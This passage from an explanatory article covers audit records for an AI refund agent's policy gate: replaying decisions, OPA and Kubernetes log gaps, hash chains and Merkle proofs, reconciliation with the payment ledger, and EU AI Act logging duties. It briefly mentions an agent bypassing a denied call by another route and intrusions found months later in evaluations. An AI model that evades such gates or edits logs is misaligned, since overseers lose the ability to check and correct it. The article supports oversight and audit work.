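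For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the alert of 20 September was that severe, the training run continued for about two hours longer than the rule allows.

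## Records that let a decision be checked afterwards

Anthropic and OpenAI found several of the 2026 breaches weeks or months later by searching stored records of old runs. Such a search depends on what someone chose to record at the time. If the shop's gate keeps no records, an outsider cannot tell whether it checked every refund in a given month or was switched off.

A decision record is the stored account of one verdict. It should show an auditor what the agent asked for and on whose behalf, which version of the rules applied, what evidence the gate had, what verdict it returned and what happened next. Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists similar questions for a cluster's audit log, including what happened, when, who initiated it and on what, but leaves out the rules and the evidence. Without those, an auditor can confirm that a gate refused a refund but can't judge whether the refusal was correct.

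### A record of one denied refund

Suppose customer 4471 has received two refunds of 190 dollars today, and the agent asks for a third. The gate on tool calls denies it, and the shop stores this record:

| Field | Value | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number | d-20417 | Which entries in other logs belong to this decision |
| Time | 14:32:07 UTC | Which day's limit applied |
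| Agent | refund-agent 4.2, image sha256:9f2c41... | Which software made the request |
| On behalf of | customer 4471, logged in | Whose case it was |
| Request | refund, order 88213, 190 dollars | The exact arguments of the call |
| Rule version | commit 5be02f7 | Which limits were in force |
| Evidence | refunds today of 190 and 190, read from the ledger at 14:32:07 | What information the gate had |
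| Verdict | deny | What the rules returned |
| Deciding rule | default | Whether a specific rule or the default produced the verdict |
| Effect | call not forwarded, error returned to the model | Whether the software obeyed the verdict |

The evidence field needs to contain a copy of the earlier refunds rather than a link to the ledger, because the ledger will have changed by the time anyone follows the link.

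The deciding rule is "default" because the shop's Rego policy denies whatever its two rules don't cover. The policy returns no reason, so a reader has to add up the refunds to find that the total would have been 570 dollars. To record "daily limit reached" as the reason, the shop has to write a rule that denies the call with that message.

The decision point can supply every field except the effect, because it returns a verdict and has no information about what the software then does with it. The enforcement point therefore has to record the effect, and the decision number links the two parts of the record.

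### Replaying the decision

To replay the decision, the auditor runs the rules from commit 5be02f7 on the recorded request and evidence. The total again comes to 570 dollars, so the policy denies the call, as the record states. The rules are ordinary code that uses no other inputs, so they return the same verdict on any machine, even years later.

It is easy to get a different answer by mixing old and new material:

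| Rules | Evidence | Verdict on replay |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded version | As recorded | deny |
| Today's version, after the shop raised the daily limit to 600 dollars | As recorded | allow |
| The recorded version | The customer's refunds on the following morning | allow |

An auditor who used either of the last two combinations would wrongly conclude that the gate had made a mistake.

Some rules call an outside service while they run, and the service may return a different result next time. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a field that stores the results so that a replay can reuse them. If a record is too large to upload, however, OPA removes this field first, so the largest records may lack the results a replay needs.

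A replay confirms that the gate applied its rules correctly to its input, but it can't show that the input was accurate. If the agent's software had left this morning's refund out of the evidence, the gate would have allowed the third call, and the replay would have produced the same decision.

A model reviewer's decision is harder to replay. The auditor needs the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings (such as the temperature) and everything the reviewer read. Jing and colleagues store every input with its hash for this reason. Even with all of this, a second run can give a different answer, or may be impossible because the vendor has withdrawn the model.

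The shop should therefore also keep the reviewer's original output. The auditor can run that text through the software that interprets the reviewer's answers and check that it produces the recorded verdict. This part of the replay is exact because it uses the model's stored answer as a fixed input. Judging whether the answer was reasonable requires statistics, so the auditor can run the same reviewer 20 times on the same input. If it denies the refund 19 times, the original denial was typical, but if it denies the refund only 11 times, the customer's result was close to chance.

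### Denials, timeouts and unreadable answers

A customer gets no money whether the gate denies the refund or the request times out, but the shop has to fix a different problem in each case.

| What happened | Verdict to record | Effect | Who should look into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules forbid the refund | deny | Blocked | Nobody, unless the customer complains |
| The ledger didn't respond and the gate fails closed | none (timeout) | Blocked | Whoever runs the ledger |
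| The software couldn't read the reviewer's answer | none (unreadable) | Blocked | Whoever maintains the reviewer's prompt and answer format |
| The ledger didn't respond and the gate fails open | none (timeout) | Paid without a check | Whoever owns the refund limit |

If the gate blocks 100 refunds in a week and timeouts caused 80 of those blocks, rewriting the rules will not prevent those 80. Unreadable answers from a model reviewer can also cause most of the blocks, as they did in one test by Jing and colleagues. Microsoft's tracing library for agents has separate functions for recording a guardrail's decision, an error and a cancellation.

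### What existing logs keep

If the shop runs its refund rules on an OPA server with decision logging turned on, it gets most of the record without writing any code. Each log entry contains a decision ID, the input, the result, the time, the address of the program that requested the decision and the revision of the rules. OPA also returns the decision ID to that program, which can attach it to the payment.

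The input may contain data that doesn't belong in a log, so OPA applies a masking policy before it uploads an event. This policy replaces the customer's number:

```
package system.log

mask contains {
  "op": "upsert",
  "path": "/input/policy_target/value/customer",
  "value": "removed"
}
```

For the refund agent, the shop also has to mask the customer's number in each earlier refund in the snapshot. OPA lists the erased and replaced fields in the event, so an auditor can at least tell that something is missing.

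Masking too much makes a replay wrong. If the shop erased the whole list of earlier refunds, its original rules would treat the missing list as a total of zero, and a replay of decision d-20417 would return "allow". The rules use the amounts but not the customer's number, so the shop can hide the number and keep the amounts. For Kubernetes clusters, Styra's *Decision Masking* shows a default policy that removes the contents of secrets before OPA logs a decision.

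OPA's log can also have gaps. Administrators can set a maximum number of events per second, and OPA discards any beyond it. They can also write drop rules that leave out whole classes of decisions. One of OPA's examples drops allowed requests, which usually make up most of the log. A shop that did this would have no logged approvals to match against its payments.

The Kubernetes audit log covers requests to the API server, including those that admission controllers reject. The log stays empty unless the API server has an audit policy file, which sets a logging level for each type of request. The Metadata level records the sender, time, action and object type, and the Request level adds the request body. Re-examining a rejected pod requires the body, because the manifest lists the images and the privileged setting. Metadata is the better choice for secrets, because the body contains the passwords.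 Admission controllers can also add notes to the log entries, which, according to KubeDojo's *Module 6.1*, can explain why a request violated a policy.

Kubernetes can also lose events when its log backend is overloaded. By default, the API server buffers up to 10,000 events being sent to an outside service and discards any that don't fit. If the service stopped responding, a server that handles 100 requests per second and logs two events for each would fill the buffer in about 50 seconds. A metric counts the lost events, so operators can at least find out that their log is incomplete.

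The `blocking-strict` setting makes the log fail closed, so the API server rejects a newly received request if it cannot write the event for it. But the example policy in the Kubernetes documentation turns off logging at the stage when a request is received. A team that copied the example and turned on `blocking-strict` would probably get no protection from it, because the server would not attempt that write.

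For the agent itself, many teams use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing a request through several programs, with each step recorded as a span. Its naming conventions for model calls and tool calls have the status "Development", according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and it had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. Field names may therefore still change, so a team that keeps traces for years should record which version of the conventions it used.

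The conventions also suit developers better than auditors. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes recording input messages optional, so by default a trace doesn't contain the email that led to a refund. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the fields for an agent's ID, name and version identify the software, while an auditor would also ask who authorised the agent and under what constraints. The shop has to add fields for those details.

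Fields for recording guardrail decisions exist, but they are not yet a common standard. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal from a Kubernetes project, calls for a span that records which rule settled the outcome and whether it allowed or denied the request. Spans for rules that didn't affect the outcome are optional. The proposal suggests that OpenTelemetry could adopt its fields later. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* has fields for a policy's identifier and version, but only the category and severity of the risk are mandatory. A valid finding can therefore omit the policy version, and without it nobody could replay the decision with confidence.

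Fleet compliance views show whether an organization's agents comply with its policies. Microsoft announced one for Foundry in November 2026 that combines signals from Azure Policy and two Microsoft security products. Administrators can list the agents that violate a policy, and developers can see which policy a particular agent failed. Such a view can show that a refund agent lacks a required filter, but decision records are still needed because a correctly configured agent can pay a wrong refund.

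### Exceptions with an owner and an expiry date

Every working gate has exceptions, and people often record them as poorly as Bashi AI did. An override or exception is a decision about the rules, so it needs its own record.

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle that costs 260 dollars. The shop decides that the agent may refund it without asking the clerk:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Rule affected | Limit of 200 dollars per call |
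| Scope | Orders for the recalled kettle, up to 260 dollars |
| Reason | The manufacturer's recall notice |
| Requested by | Head of customer service |
| Owner | Head of finance, who approved it |
| Valid | 1 to 31 March |
| Decisions that used it | Added automatically |

The gate should enforce the exception's expiry date itself. If someone has to remember to delete a line from a settings file, the higher limit may still be in force the following year. An extension should require a new approval, so that the owner has to look at how often the agent used the exception.

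The expiry date also affects replay. If the rule compares the date with the computer's clock, a replay in April will send a valid refund from March to the clerk. The rule should compare it with the time in the recorded request.

When the clerk approves a single refund, the record should include his name and what he had in front of him, such as the photograph of the kettle. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that evidence of human oversight should include a named reviewer, the authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, and that an organisational chart does not count.

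### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A record is weak evidence if the people it might incriminate can edit it. An employee who let a friend's refund through could change the amount in the log from 1,900 to 190 dollars. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the hash of everything before a record in that record's own hash:

```
H1 = hash(record 1)
H2 = hash(H1, record 2)
H3 = hash(H2, record 3)
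...
```

If the employee changes record 2, H2 changes, and so do H3 and every later hash. But an employee who controls the log can recompute them all, which takes a computer seconds for a million short records. So the shop has to give the latest hash at regular intervals to somebody outside its control, such as its auditor. Once the auditor has H1000, nobody can alter the first thousand records without producing a different H1000. If the shop sends a hash every hour, an employee can still rewrite records added since the last hash was sent.

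A signature from the shop would not replace the outside copy, because whoever holds the shop's key could sign the altered version too.

Hash chains are slow to check. Suppose a customer disputes a refund, and the shop wants to prove that a particular record was among the million in the log that the auditor's hash covers. The auditor has to recompute the chain from that record to the end. Even if the shop supplies only a 32-byte hash for each later record, the auditor needs half a million of these hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

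A Merkle tree shortens the proof. The shop hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then those results in pairs, until one hash is left, called the root. With eight records, the tree is:

```
                       root
                /               \
           h1-4                   h5-8
          /    \                 /    \
      h1-2      h3-4         h5-6      h7-8
      /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
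     h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the shop hands over the record and three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h3-4.
3. Combine h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4.
4. Combine h1-4 with h5-8 and compare the result with the root received earlier.

If the two roots match, record 3 was in the log when the shop sent the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record among a million (roughly 2^20) takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

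The shop can also use a few hashes to prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records in the same order, with any new records added after them. An auditor who receives a root every day can ask for this proof each time. The shop could still keep two logs and send the root of one to its auditor and the root of the other to a regulator. The auditor and the regulator would have to compare roots to notice.

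Neither structure can show whether a record is true. If the gate's software writes "allow" and "190 dollars" while the payment service pays 1,900 dollars, the false record enters the tree like any other. A tree also cannot reveal that a record is missing if nobody wrote it.

### Matching records with the payment ledger

The most serious gap in any gate's log is the action that never reached the gate. The goodwill credits that the shop's programmers added without a check would not appear in the log, and every record in it would still pass a replay. To find missing actions, the shop has to start from a list of what happened. For refunds, that list is the payment service's ledger, which the agent must not be able to write to.

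Reconciliation compares the two lists in both directions. If the shop's software attaches the decision number to each payment, most entries match automatically. Without the number, the shop has to match them by customer, amount and time, which is ambiguous when a customer receives two $190 refunds on the same day.

| Gate's record | Payment ledger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| allow, 190 dollars | 190 dollars | The gate worked as intended |
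| deny | No payment | The gate worked as intended |
| No record | 190 dollars | The payment bypassed the gate, or the log lost the record |
| deny | 190 dollars | The enforcement point ignored the verdict, or the agent found another route |
| allow, 190 dollars | 1,900 dollars | The amount changed after the check |
| One allow, 190 dollars | Two payments of 190 dollars | The software repeated the call after an error |
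| allow, 190 dollars | No payment | The payment failed or is still pending |

The third row shows why lost records matter. If the shop pays 2,000 refunds a month and its log loses 1% of the approvals, 20 payments a month will appear to have bypassed the gate. Staff who investigate 20 false leads every month will probably stop looking, and a real bypass would then go unnoticed. This is a good reason to keep allowed decisions in the log.

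The shop can also use the ledger to find errors in the evidence. It can add up each customer's payments per day and list every total above 500 dollars. If customer 4471 appears with a total of 570 dollars, the gate must have missed something, even if all three records show "allow" and all three replays reproduce that decision. The auditor can then compare the evidence field of each record with the ledger to find which refund was missing from the evidence.

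Reconciliation works only for actions that leave an entry somewhere outside the agent's control. Emails can be matched against the mail server's log, and database changes against the database's own log. If the agent reveals one customer's address in a reply to another, the mail server will log the message like any other, so a person or program has to read it to find the disclosure.

### Privacy and retention

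Decision records accumulate data that privacy law restricts, such as names, orders, complaints and photographs. But if a company deletes them early, it may be unable to investigate an incident it discovers late. The earliest intrusion in Anthropic's evaluations went unnoticed for about three months, so a company that deleted its records after 30 days would have had none left from the time of the intrusion.

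The shop could store the customer's email separately and delete it after a few months, while keeping the amounts, rule version, verdict and a hash of the email for longer. An auditor could still replay the fixed rules after the deletion, because they never used the email. But if a model reviewer read the email, the auditor could no longer test it on the same input.

If a record contained only a customer number and an amount, somebody with access to its hash could work out the contents by trying every combination. With 10,000 customers and 200 possible amounts, there are 2 million combinations, which a laptop can test in seconds. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing prevents this. When the shop deletes the record and its random value, the hash stays in the tree, so the proofs for other records still work, but nobody can guess the deleted contents from it.

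### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law on logs for AI systems, and its logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but the duties would apply if the shop used an AI system to rank job applicants.

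Three articles deal with logs:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the design of the system | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | They keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, meaning organisations that use the system | They keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

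*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and that the choice depends on the risk assessment and the system's purpose. Article 12 doesn't mention rule versions, replay, hash chains or signatures.

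Baig and Kazmi's *Article 19* summarises the provider's duty to keep logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the deployer's. Both must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls this minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The duty covers only logs "under their control", so a company whose agent runs entirely on a vendor's machines may have few logs to keep, unless its contract gives it access to them.

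These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation. Companies also lack detailed technical standards to follow. The regulation cites delays in preparing standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

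*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions will not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. No court or regulator has to follow this interpretation, but GitHub's record of the approvals at Bashi AI had the gap the paper describes.

Vendors describe their products in stronger terms than the law supports. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* presents hash chains, Merkle roots and a log of every inference step as its answer to Article 12. The law requires neither the cryptography nor a record of every step, though both may be useful. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes, under the heading "Evidence and proof of compliance", a product that applies versioned OPA rules, including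 limits on refunds, and records each decision with its context. Versioned rules make replay possible, but Article 26 also requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and report serious incidents. A log can't prove that an organisation did all of this well.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, those with more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028. Similar laws in California and New York do not require such an audit. The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million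 for later ones.

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill also sets rules on auditors' access and on how developers report, retain and publish the results. The audit covers the developer's own compliance. The duties shared by the three states' laws include following a published framework for catastrophic risks and reporting critical safety incidents (DLA Piper, 2026). A developer could use decision records from its internal gates as evidence that it followed its framework. The shop, which only uses such a developer's model, would not need an audit under SB0315, and its customers would have no right to one.
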